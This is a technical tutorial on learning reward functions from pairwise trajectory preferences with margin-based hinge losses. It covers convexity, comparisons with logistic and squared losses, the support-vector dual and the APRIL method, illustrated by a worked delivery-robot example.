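# Fitting reward functions to pairwise trajectory preferences with margin-based hinge losses

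## The data, the reward model and the aim of the fit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a video game, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The rule would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and an agent can score well on a rough version of the rule without doing what anyone wanted.

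In preference-based reward learning, people compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent then trains on that function instead of a hand-written one. The fitting step uses a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate reward function matches the choices. A margin-based hinge loss adds a penalty for every pair in which the preferred behaviour does not outscore the other by a set margin, and the penalty is proportional to the shortfall.

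### Trajectories, returns and preference pairs

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed, and an action is what the agent does in that state. A trajectory τ is a finite sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on for T steps. A segment is a piece of a trajectory. Some papers use these terms differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses "trajectory" only for infinite sequences and calls finite ones fragments.

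A reward function r_θ assigns a number to each step, and θ stands for the adjustable parameters inside it. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

R_θ(τ) = r_θ(s₀, a₀) + γ r_θ(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_θ(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total, which is what Christiano and colleagues used for their clips. They point out that this amounts to assuming that the person does not care when in the clip things happen.

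A preference pair (τ⁺, τ⁻) consists of two trajectories, the first of which a person judged to be better. N trajectories give at most N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs can grow much faster than the number of trajectories. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used training sets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, which 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, respectively, are enough to supply. Human judges also need the option of not picking a winner. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which they recorded as a half-and-half label, or as impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair. In every pair here, one trajectory is strictly preferred.

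### Why people compare instead of scoring

Asking people to compare two items can give better data than asking them to score each one, even though a comparison yields a single bit and a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) sets out the argument for scores, which is that they carry more information and can be sorted to recover the comparisons. When it tested people across a variety of tasks, however, a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison, and sorting noisy scores does not give the order that people would have chosen directly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise argues that converting scores to comparisons is harmless only if both have the same kind of error, which they did not in its experiments.

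Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare trajectories consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially on simulated robot tasks. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. To remove human error, they also fitted one reward model to the true total reward of each clip and another to comparisons derived from the true reward. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were harder to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of data consistently worked better.

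More recent evidence points the same way, with some caveats. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated trajectories from two simulated robot tasks and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Some of that variation may be because participants cared about something the environment's reward leaves out. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models judging descriptions of a simulated lander showed a related weakness. Both ordered the descriptions more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. The stronger model gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties, versus 2.7% when it compared the descriptions directly.

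Ratings have some advantages over comparisons, since they take one click, are plentiful, and do not require anyone to hold two videos in mind at once. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, report that most published studies favour comparisons, but show a setting in which a mixture of the two beats either alone for the same budget. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) stresses that a comparison's usefulness depends heavily on which two items the designer pairs. Developers of language models commonly train on relative judgements, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

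### The aim as a set of inequalities

The fit should find parameters θ for which every preferred trajectory has the higher return:

R_θ(τ⁺) > R_θ(τ⁻) for every pair.

The return gap for a pair is z = R_θ(τ⁺) − R_θ(τ⁻), and the aim of the fit is z > 0 for every pair. This aim assumes that people judge a trajectory by its total reward, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. How hard the inequalities are to solve depends on the form of r_θ.

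A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a). The features φ are fixed functions of state and action, chosen beforehand, and the fit adjusts only the weights θ. The (discounted) sum of the features along a trajectory is its feature total Φ(τ), and the return is θᵀΦ(τ). With the feature difference Δ = Φ(τ⁺) − Φ(τ⁻), the return gap is z = θᵀΔ, so each comparison contributes one vector and one linear inequality. Typical driving features, in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), are the average speed and the smallest distance to another car. The smallest distance is a property of the whole drive and not a sum over steps, so a fit that uses it has inequalities of the same form but yields a score for drives and no reward for single steps. The weak point is the choice of features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward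 Function Features*, found that they could predict people's choices better by adding to the hand-coded driving features one that a neural network had learned from the comparisons.

A neural reward uses a network with weights θ to compute r_θ from the raw state and action, so nobody has to name the features. The network in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Lambert describes the usual reward model for chatbots, which is much larger, as a whole language model plus a small linear layer that turns the model's last internal representation of an answer into one score. The answer then counts as a trajectory of a single step. With a neural reward, the inequalities are still z > 0, but z is no longer a linear function of θ.

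### A small example

Suppose a delivery robot has made three trips, A, B and C, all with the same number of steps. Two features describe each trip: the progress it made and the number of collisions. The feature totals are A = (3, 1), B = (2, 0) and C = (1, 2). A person prefers B to A, A to C, and B to C. Writing θ = (θ₁, θ₂) for the weights on progress and collisions, the data come to this:

| Preference | Feature difference Δ | Inequality |
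|---|---|---|
| B over A | (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1) | −θ₁ − θ₂ > 0 |
| A over C | (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1) | 2θ₁ − θ₂ > 0 |
| B over C | (2, 0) − (1, 2) = (1, −2) | θ₁ − 2θ₂ > 0 |

The third difference is the sum of the first two, so any weights that satisfy the first two inequalities also satisfy the third. The weights θ = (1, −2) add one point for each unit of progress and subtract two for each collision. They give returns of 2 for B, 1 for A and −3 for C, which is the right order.

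Many other weights also fit the preferences. With θ = (0, −1), progress has no effect on the return, and the trips have returns of 0, −1 and −2, which is the right order. With θ = (−1, −3), progress lowers the return, but the returns of −2, −6 and −7 are still in the right order. The preferred trip has fewer collisions in all three pairs, so collisions alone can explain every choice. One more comparison, between two trips with equal collisions and unequal progress, would determine the sign of θ₁.

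### What no number of comparisons can fix

Other ambiguities in the reward remain no matter how many pairs people judge. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, which doesn't change their order. For example, (10, −20) and (0.001, −0.002) both rank the three trips exactly as (1, −2) does. A return gap of 1 is therefore meaningless until something else fixes the unit.

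Error-free comparisons give only the order of returns, and Skalse and colleagues show that this can leave more than the reward function's scale undetermined. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. People who compare the outcomes will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average in the first case and +0.5 in the second, so two reward functions that agree with every comparison lead to opposite actions. If people make mistakes more often when two returns are close, however, and do so in a known mathematical pattern, the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact pattern and on unlimited data.

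A constant added to the reward of every step is a separate problem, and its effect depends on length. Take γ = 1 and two trajectories of five steps each, with returns 4 and 3. Adding 1 per step turns these into 9 and 8, and the gap is still 1. Now let the first trajectory have only two steps:

| Constant added per step | Return, 2 steps | Return, 5 steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
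| +1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the gap between two trajectories' returns by c times their difference in length, so a positive c favors longer trajectories and a negative c favors shorter ones.

If the two segments in a training pair differ in length, a constant added to the reward at every step can be fitted to choices that people made for other reasons. If the segments always have the same length, the comparisons don't determine the constant, but it can still affect what the agent does later. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Raising that reward to +1 changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, mainly because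 when an episode ends gives away information about the task, and they normalized the fitted rewards to have an average of zero. Chatbot reward models mostly avoid the problem because they give each whole answer a single score, so an added constant cancels when two answers are compared, whatever their lengths.

### Counting violations, and what convexity means

The most direct approach would be to look for parameters that minimise the number of inequalities that fail. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) calls this number the 0-1 loss and notes that it depends only on the direction of a predicted preference, not its strength. The 0-1 loss is a sensible way to check a finished reward function, but it is nearly useless as something to minimise by small adjustments.

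The delivery robot example shows why. With the weight on progress fixed at θ₁ = 1, the number of failed inequalities depends only on the weight on collisions, θ₂. No inequality fails for θ₂ below −1, one fails (B over A) from −1 up to ½, two fail from ½ up to 2, and all three fail from 2 upwards. Methods for training reward functions usually measure the slope of the loss and move downhill, but the graph of this count is a staircase, with zero slope everywhere except at the three jumps, where the slope is undefined. If the search starts at θ₂ = 0, the gap for B over A is −1. Moving to θ₂ = −0.9 changes the gap to −0.1, which is nearly a solution, but the count is still one, so the search can't use it to tell which direction is better.

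The staircase is also not convex. A function of one variable is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. A bowl is convex, and so is a V with a sharp corner. A curve with two separate valleys is not, because the line joining the valley floors runs underneath the hump between them. The staircase is not convex because the count is 0 at θ₂ = −1.5 and 1 at θ₂ = 0, so the line joining those points has height ½ halfway between them, where the count is already 1.

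A loss with many parameters is convex if the loss at any mixture of two parameter vectors is at most the same mixture of their two losses. Any point where no small step lowers the loss is then a lowest point overall, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one. If some distant point had a lower loss, the straight line from the current loss to that one would slope downward, and since the loss never rises above the line, even a tiny step toward the distant point would lower it. Several points can share the lowest loss if they lie in a flat region. Fageot and colleagues rule that out for their own loss, in which scores are linear in the parameters, by adding a penalty on large parameters that curves any flat region and leaves a single lowest point.

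## Writing the hinge loss for a pair of trajectories

The number of failed inequalities changes only in jumps, so it gives a search no useful gradient. The hinge loss instead gives each failed pair a penalty that shrinks linearly as its return gap approaches the required size.

### From an inequality to a loss

The aim of the fit was z > 0 for every pair. A strict inequality is awkward to optimise because it has no smallest solution: whatever positive gap a search finds, half of that gap would also do. The derivation therefore starts from the weaker requirement

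z ≥ 0 for every pair.

A reward function that gives zero at every step satisfies this requirement perfectly. Every return is 0 and so is every gap, and an agent would learn nothing from such a reward. Demanding a positive gap m, the margin, rules it out:

z ≥ m for every pair.

For a linear reward, changing the margin m only rescales the reward unless the fit also penalises large weights. The examples below use m = 1.

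Often no parameters satisfy every inequality. If someone prefers trip A to trip B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, one of the two gaps must be zero or negative. So each pair i gets an allowance ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi), which is the amount by which it may fall short:

zᵢ ≥ m − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The fit then looks for the parameters that make the sum of the allowances as small as possible. For any given parameters, the smallest possible allowance is easy to work out. A pair with zᵢ ≥ m needs none, and any other pair needs exactly m − zᵢ. A single formula covers both cases, ξᵢ = max(0, m − zᵢ), and putting it into the sum removes the allowances from the problem:

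L(θ) = Σᵢ max(0, m − zᵢ).

Each term is the hinge loss of one pair. Its graph falls in a straight line to zero at z = m and stays at zero for larger z, like a partly open hinge.

Setting m = 0 in this formula makes the all-zero reward optimal again, because each term becomes max(0, −z) and the all-zero reward has a loss of 0. With a linear reward, a search can even move towards it, because halving all the weights of a reward that misorders some pairs halves its loss without correcting any pair.

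### A ceiling on the number of misordered pairs

Call a pair misordered if z ≤ 0, so that ties count as failures. The hinge loss of a misordered pair is m − z, which is at least m, and no pair has a negative loss. Hence

Σᵢ max(0, m − zᵢ) ≥ m × (number of misordered pairs).

With m = 1, a total loss of 2.6 guarantees that at most two pairs are misordered, and a total below 1 guarantees that none are. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, gives this bound as the reason for minimising shortfalls. Finding the linear scoring function with the fewest misordered pairs is NP-hard, so no known method is reliably fast on large data sets, but minimising an upper bound on the count is much easier.

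The delivery robot from the previous section shows the difference between the count and the bound. With the weight on progress fixed at θ₁ = 1, the pairs A over C and B over C have gaps of at least 1 for every value of θ₂ below, so only B over A adds to the loss:

| Collision weight θ₂ | Gap for B over A | Misordered pairs | Total hinge loss (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
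| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between θ₂ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.9, where the count gave the search no guidance, the hinge loss nearly halves.

The bound can be loose. At θ₂ = −1.5 the order is already right, but the loss is still 0.5. More seriously, a single pair with a gap of −9 has a loss of 10, the same as ten ties, so the fit may leave several pairs slightly misordered to correct one that is badly misordered. The parameters with the lowest hinge loss therefore may not misorder the fewest pairs.

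### The slope and the update

The hinge loss, as a function of z, has slope −1 below the margin m and slope 0 above it. At z = m the graph has a corner, so the slope is undefined. A program can use any subgradient there, meaning any number from −1 to 0, and the usual choice is 0.

Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps against the slope of the loss. Write ∇R_θ(τ) for the gradient of a return, the list of rates at which the return changes as each parameter changes, and η for the step size. For a pair with z < m the update is

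θ ← θ + η [∇R_θ(τ⁺) − ∇R_θ(τ⁻)],

and for a pair that meets its margin θ stays as it is. Suppose that the reward is a table with one separate entry for each combination of state and action, and that γ = 1. The update then adds η to an entry each time τ⁺ passes through it and subtracts η each time τ⁻ does. Steps that the two trajectories share cancel out.

For a linear reward, the bracketed term is the feature difference Δ. In the next table, the delivery robot's weights start at zero, and each step adds 0.1 × Δ for every pair whose gap is still below 1.

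| Step | Weights θ | B over A | A over C | B over C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.7) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | (0, −0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | (0.1, −1.1) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The preference for B over C meets its margin after one step and doesn't affect later steps. The preference for A over C meets its margin at step 2, but by step 5 the corrections for B over A have pushed its reward difference back below 1, so it contributes to the final step. The search then stops because every pair has zero loss.

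This update widens the gap between the two returns. It is often described as raising the reward along τ⁺ and lowering it along τ⁻, which is exactly right for the lookup table but not always true when trajectories share parameters. Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the only active pair is B over A. B's return falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though B is preferred, and A's falls further, from 0.3 to −0.1. Both trips made progress, and the update lowered the weight on progress because A had made more of it.

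In large data sets, many pairs soon stop contributing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, trained language models on pairs of answers with a hinge loss. The share of pairs that had already met the margin rose from 48% to 58% between training steps 200 and 400, and the model reached its best performance while learning from only about half of the data. They see this filtering as useful against overfitting, but consider it a drawback that all the remaining pairs get the same weight, however far they are from the margin.

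### Hinge, logistic and squared losses compared

The main alternative to the hinge loss is the logistic loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. In this model each item has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If a trajectory's strength is the exponential of its return, the probability that τ⁺ wins is the sigmoid of the return gap z, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The negative logarithm of this probability is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)). Another alternative, the squared loss (z − m)², penalises gaps above the margin m as well as below it.

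| Gap z | Hinge loss | Slope | Logistic loss | Slope | Squared loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | −1 | 2.13 | −0.88 | 9 | −6 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 (corner) | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4 | 4 |

For badly misordered pairs, the hinge and logistic losses behave almost identically, since the slope of the logistic loss approaches −1 as z falls. They differ on pairs that are already in the right order. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing such pairs further apart, although ever more weakly. The squared loss increases again when the gap is large, so a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has four times the loss of a tie. That is reasonable when the data include a measured difference for the gap to match, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites earlier ranking and regression methods that use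 pairwise squared losses for this purpose. When the data only record which trajectory won, there is no reason to penalize a large gap.

The hinge loss is also the limit, as β grows, of a logistic loss with margin m and sharpness β, (1/β) log(1 + exp(β(m − z))). The slope of this logistic loss is minus the sigmoid of β(m − z). With β = 10 and m = 1, the slope is −0.993 at z = 0.5 and −0.007 at z = 1.5, close to the hinge loss's switch from −1 to 0. Wu and colleagues use the same limit to connect their hinge method to an earlier logistic one. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot reward model on pairs of single moments with a logistic loss that divides the gap by a "temperature", the inverse of β. They set the temperature to 2 and call it perhaps the most important setting in their training.

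### From ranking search results to learning rewards

The derivation through allowances comes from support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two groups of points with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) adapted the method in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* to objects with ordered grades, such as documents that are relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a search. They turned every two objects with different grades into one training example, the difference x⁺ − x⁻ between their features. Each example has to satisfy wᵀ(x⁺ − x⁻) ≥ 1 − ξ, and the fit minimises ‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, where the constant C sets how much a shortfall matters relative to the size of the weights w. With θ in place of w and feature totals in place of x, this is the hinge loss with m = 1 plus a penalty on large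 weights.

Herbrich and colleagues also gave a reason to want large gaps. If a scoring function orders all its training pairs correctly, its error rate on new pairs has an upper bound that gets tighter as the smallest gap in the training data grows. They tested the method on 107 documents graded for one medical query. After training on 6 to 24 of them, it ordered the rest more accurately than a support vector machine that treated the grades as unrelated categories.

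Joachims applied the same constraints to search-engine logs, and the method became known as the ranking support vector machine. Clicks are poor evidence of absolute quality. In one earlier test, users clicked links of nearly the same average rank under three ranking functions, although people judged the functions to be substantially different in quality. But a user who skips the second link and clicks the third has probably seen both, so the click reveals a preference for the third. Joachims fitted a linear scoring function to such preferences and reported better results than Google's for a particular group of users after a couple of hundred training examples. He also noted that the problem is the same as ordinary support vector classification of feature differences, so existing software could solve it with little change.

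Deep reward learning mostly uses the logistic loss instead. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trace the standard approach to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and find that most later methods keep its loss and change other things, such as how many comparisons people have to make. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) also uses the logistic loss, following most earlier work. For language models, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the logistic loss the default, and Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model canonical.

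The logistic loss has a practical advantage in handling ties. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a preference in each direction. The average of the two logistic losses is lowest at z = 0, so a tie pulls the two returns together. The average of the two hinge losses is constant between z = −m and z = m, so a tie has no effect on a gap within that range. Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss also turns each gap into a probability, which matters when people's choices are noisy.

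### Does the choice of loss make a difference?

The most thorough comparison comes from language models trained directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward function. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. The gap z is the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, multiplied by a constant β. With a hinge loss and m = 1, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the difference in scores reaches 1/β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

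Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that three methods of this kind differ mainly in the loss they apply to the gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the logistic loss, SLiC uses the hinge loss, and IPO uses the squared loss. Other classification losses would also work if they slope downwards at z = 0, so that the lowest loss lies at a positive gap. A hinge loss with m = 0 fails this condition because it is already at its minimum when z = 0.

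Their analysis explains how each loss holds the model back. Near z = 0, a smooth loss f is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) z + ½ f″(0) z².

The middle term increases the gap, and the last term, which grows with the square of the gap, pulls the model back towards its starting point. The strength of this pull is measured by the ratio of f″(0) to the size of f′(0), which is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss with m = 1. The logistic loss therefore needs twice the β for the same restraint. The approximation does not work for the hinge loss, which is linear at z = 0 and restrains the model by becoming flat at the margin. In an example from Tang and colleagues with three possible answers and preferences that never vary, the logistic loss drove the model to give the top answer every time, even with β = 1, while the hinge and squared losses kept it closer to its original mix of answers.

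The losses differed much less on a realistic task, where the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with six losses and many values of β, and judged quality with a larger, 11-billion-parameter model. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high. The best β was around 1 for the squared loss and its one-sided variant, and mostly around 10 for the others, including hinge and logistic. In a second test, another language model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well.

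Later results for language models agree. Wu and colleagues compared their hinge loss with a logistic loss that has the same margin, on a benchmark where a judge compares chatbot answers. The logistic loss improved as they raised β from 1 to 10, which made it more like a hinge. The hinge loss did about as well as the best logistic setting, winning 51.1% of comparisons with one model and 66.6% with another. However, they were testing their own method, and its performance depended heavily on the margin. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a hinge loss sometimes beat the usual logistic one at scoring chains of reasoning, but it applied the loss to the scores of single chains labelled correct or incorrect rather than to pairs.

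Direct comparisons of hinge and logistic losses on trajectory preferences are hard to find. In the closest recent work, Muslimani and colleagues compared the logistic loss with one based on the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. Their loss levels off at both ends, so badly misordered pairs and clearly correct ones both have little effect on the fitted reward. In three simulated control tasks with human preferences, its average results were somewhat better than those of the logistic loss, but none of the differences in the main performance measure was statistically significant.

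The difference was clear in a racing game, where Muslimani and colleagues fitted a single weight, on progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons based on lap times. The logistic loss gave a weight of 0.5 and the tanh loss gave 7.0. Agents trained on the resulting rewards had average best laps of 277.7 and 270.7 seconds, respectively. They attribute the low weight to a subset of misordered pairs whose gradients cancelled out those of the correctly ordered pairs. A hinge loss would probably have the same problem, because its slope stays at −1 however badly a pair is misordered and is zero for pairs that have met the margin.

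## Fitting a linear reward: the convex case

When the reward is linear and the features and discount are fixed, the total hinge loss is convex in the weights θ. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum.

### Why the loss is convex

The return of a trajectory is θᵀΦ(τ), so the return gap of a pair is θᵀΔ, and the pair falls short of its margin by m − θᵀΔ. This is a constant minus a weighted sum of the parameters. Such a function is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line, a flat plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. Take any two weight vectors a and b and mix them as θ = ta + (1 − t)b, with t between 0 and 1. An affine function takes exactly the same mixture of its two values:

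m − θᵀΔ = t(m − aᵀΔ) + (1 − t)(m − bᵀΔ).

The hinge loss is the larger of this number and zero. Replacing each bracket on the right with its own hinge loss cannot lower the right-hand side, and it guarantees that the right-hand side is at least zero. Therefore

max(0, m − θᵀΔ) ≤ t max(0, m − aᵀΔ) + (1 − t) max(0, m − bᵀΔ),

which is the definition of convexity for the loss of one pair. Adding up these inequalities over all pairs gives the same inequality for the total, so the total loss is convex too. For the delivery robot with m = 1, the loss is 3 at (0, 0) and 0.5 at (0.5, −1). Halfway between them, at (0.25, −0.5), it is 0.75, well below the average of 1.75.

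The argument works for any convex function of the gap, including the logistic and squared losses. It does not cover the tanh loss that Muslimani and colleagues tried in their racing game, because a curve that levels off at both ends is not convex.

### What has to stay fixed

The loss is convex in the weights however complicated the features are, provided that the fit does not change the features or the discount γ. Suppose that γ is fitted too, and that the preferred trajectory earns one unit of a feature on its second step while the other trajectory earns none. With a weight w on that feature, the gap is wγ and the loss is max(0, 1 − wγ). The loss is 1 at w = 0, γ = 0.5, and 0 at w = 1, γ = 1. Halfway between, at w = 0.5, γ = 0.75, it is 0.625, which is above 0.5, the average of the losses at those two points. The loss is therefore not convex in w and γ together.

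Learning the features causes a worse problem. Suppose the feature is a sensor reading multiplied by an adjustable number v, and the preferred trajectory's reading is one unit higher, so the reward gap is wv. The loss is zero at w = v = 1 and at w = v = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at w = v = 0. The loss therefore has two separate valleys, and gradient descent that starts at w = v = 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero in both w and v.

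An uncertain discount is fairly easy to handle because it is only one number. A designer can solve a separate convex problem for θ at each of several values, say γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and compare the results on held-out pairs.

### Many best rewards, and how a penalty picks one

Convexity rules out local minima that are not global, but many weight vectors can share the lowest loss. For the delivery robot with m = 1, the loss is zero exactly when −θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1 and 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1, since these two inequalities imply the requirement for B over C. The weights that satisfy both form a wedge with its tip at (0, −1).

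The step size determines which of these points a search finds. At θ = (0, 0), all three pairs fall short of the margin, and their feature differences add up to (2, −4), so a step of size 0.25 leads to (0.5, −1). At that point, only B over A still falls short, by 0.5. A second step adds 0.25 × (−1, −1) and reaches (0.25, −1.25), where the loss is zero. The earlier search, with steps of size 0.1, stopped at (0.1, −1.1).

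These rewards agree on the three trips but not on other trips. The last column of the table shows how much the return changes if a trip makes 8 more units of progress and has one more collision.

| Weights θ | Origin | Gaps: B over A, A over C, B over C | 8 more progress, 1 more collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, −1.25) | steps of 0.25 | 1, 1.75, 2.75 | +0.75 |
| (0.1, −1.1) | steps of 0.1 | 1, 1.3, 2.3 | −0.3 |
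| (0, −1) | tip of the wedge | 1, 1, 2 | −1 |
| (−0.1, −1.3) | picked by hand | 1.4, 1.1, 2.5 | −2.1 |

A robot trained on the weights from the larger steps would accept the extra collision, but one trained on the weights from the smaller steps would not. With (0, −1) the robot gets no reward for delivering anything, and with (−0.1, −1.3) it gets the most reward by standing still. All four weight vectors have zero loss, so adding a margin to the inequalities still doesn't determine the sign of the progress weight.

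The usual remedy is to add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The total is still convex, and it has only one minimiser. The reason is the identity

‖(a + b)/2‖² = ½‖a‖² + ½‖b‖² − ¼‖a − b‖².

If two different vectors a and b both had the lowest total, their midpoint would have a hinge loss no higher than the average of their hinge losses and a penalty strictly lower than the average of their penalties. Its total would then be lower than the lowest total, which is impossible.

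For the delivery robot, any positive λ up to 1.5 gives (0, −1), the shortest vector in the wedge. With λ = 2, the penalty is strong enough to leave one margin unmet, and the best weights are (0.1, −0.8), with a gap of 0.7 for B over A. The progress weight has gone from zero to positive, although the comparisons are the same. A unique answer is convenient because two people who run the same fit get the same reward, but the penalty favors that answer because its weights are small, which is not evidence about what people want.

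The choice also depends on units. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the feature 100 times larger, so the same effect needs a weight 100 times smaller, and the penalty on that weight almost disappears. Designers therefore usually put all features on a similar scale before fitting.

### The quadratic program and its dual

The regularised problem takes a standard form in Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, a method for training an agent from comparisons. In the notation used here, it is:

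minimise ½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to θᵀΔᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair i.

The ξᵢ are the shortfall allowances from the previous section, so their sum is the total hinge loss with m = 1. Dividing the objective by C shows that C = 1/λ. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, which general-purpose software can solve. When no pair falls short, minimising ‖θ‖ is equivalent to maximising the smallest gap relative to the length of θ. Herbrich and colleagues' error bound is lower when this ratio is larger.

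Every quadratic program of this kind has a partner, its dual, with one unknown αᵢ ≥ 0 per pair instead of one weight per feature. To derive it, multiply each constraint by its αᵢ and subtract it from the objective:

½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ(θᵀΔᵢ − 1 + ξᵢ).

For fixed αᵢ, setting the slope in θ to zero gives θ = Σᵢ αᵢΔᵢ. The allowances appear only as (C − αᵢ)ξᵢ, so the expression has a lowest value only if αᵢ ≤ C, and then the best ξᵢ contributes nothing. Putting these results back gives the dual:

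maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½‖Σᵢ αᵢΔᵢ‖²
subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every pair i.

Support vector machines often have one more constraint, which comes from adding a constant to every score. Here such a constant would cancel when one trajectory's score is subtracted from the other's, so the constraint is absent. The objective depends on the feature differences only through their inner products ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ, which makes it possible to use kernels.

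Any permitted set of αᵢ gives a lower bound on the original objective, and at the solution the two values are equal. This gives a quick way to check an answer. For the delivery robot, take dual weights of 2/3 for B over A, 1/3 for A over C and 0 for B over C. Then

θ = ⅔(−1, −1) + ⅓(2, −1) = (0, −1).

The original objective is ½ × 1 = ½, since no pair falls short, and the dual objective is 1 − ½ = ½. The values match, so no other weights give a lower original objective, provided that C is at least 2/3.

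A pair that exceeds its margin has a dual weight of zero, and a pair that falls short has the maximum weight, C. Only a pair exactly on its margin can have a weight in between. Since θ is the sum of the αᵢΔᵢ, the pairs with non-zero dual weights, known as support vectors, completely determine the reward.

Deleting the preference for B over C, which has a dual weight of zero, doesn't change the solution. Deleting the preference for B over A changes it to (⅓, −⅓), which gives trips A and B the same return of ⅔. When rechecking a few labels by hand, it therefore makes sense to start with the pairs that have the largest dual weights, because a mistake in one of those has shifted the reward, which may not be true of mistakes elsewhere.

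### APRIL: solving the program again after every comparison

Akrour and colleagues had swarm robotics in mind, where a designer may know what the whole swarm should do but not how to reward a single robot. In each round of their method, the agent shows an expert a trajectory, and the expert judges whether it is better than the best one so far. The program adds that answer as a constraint, updates its model of the expert's preferences, and chooses the next behaviour to show.

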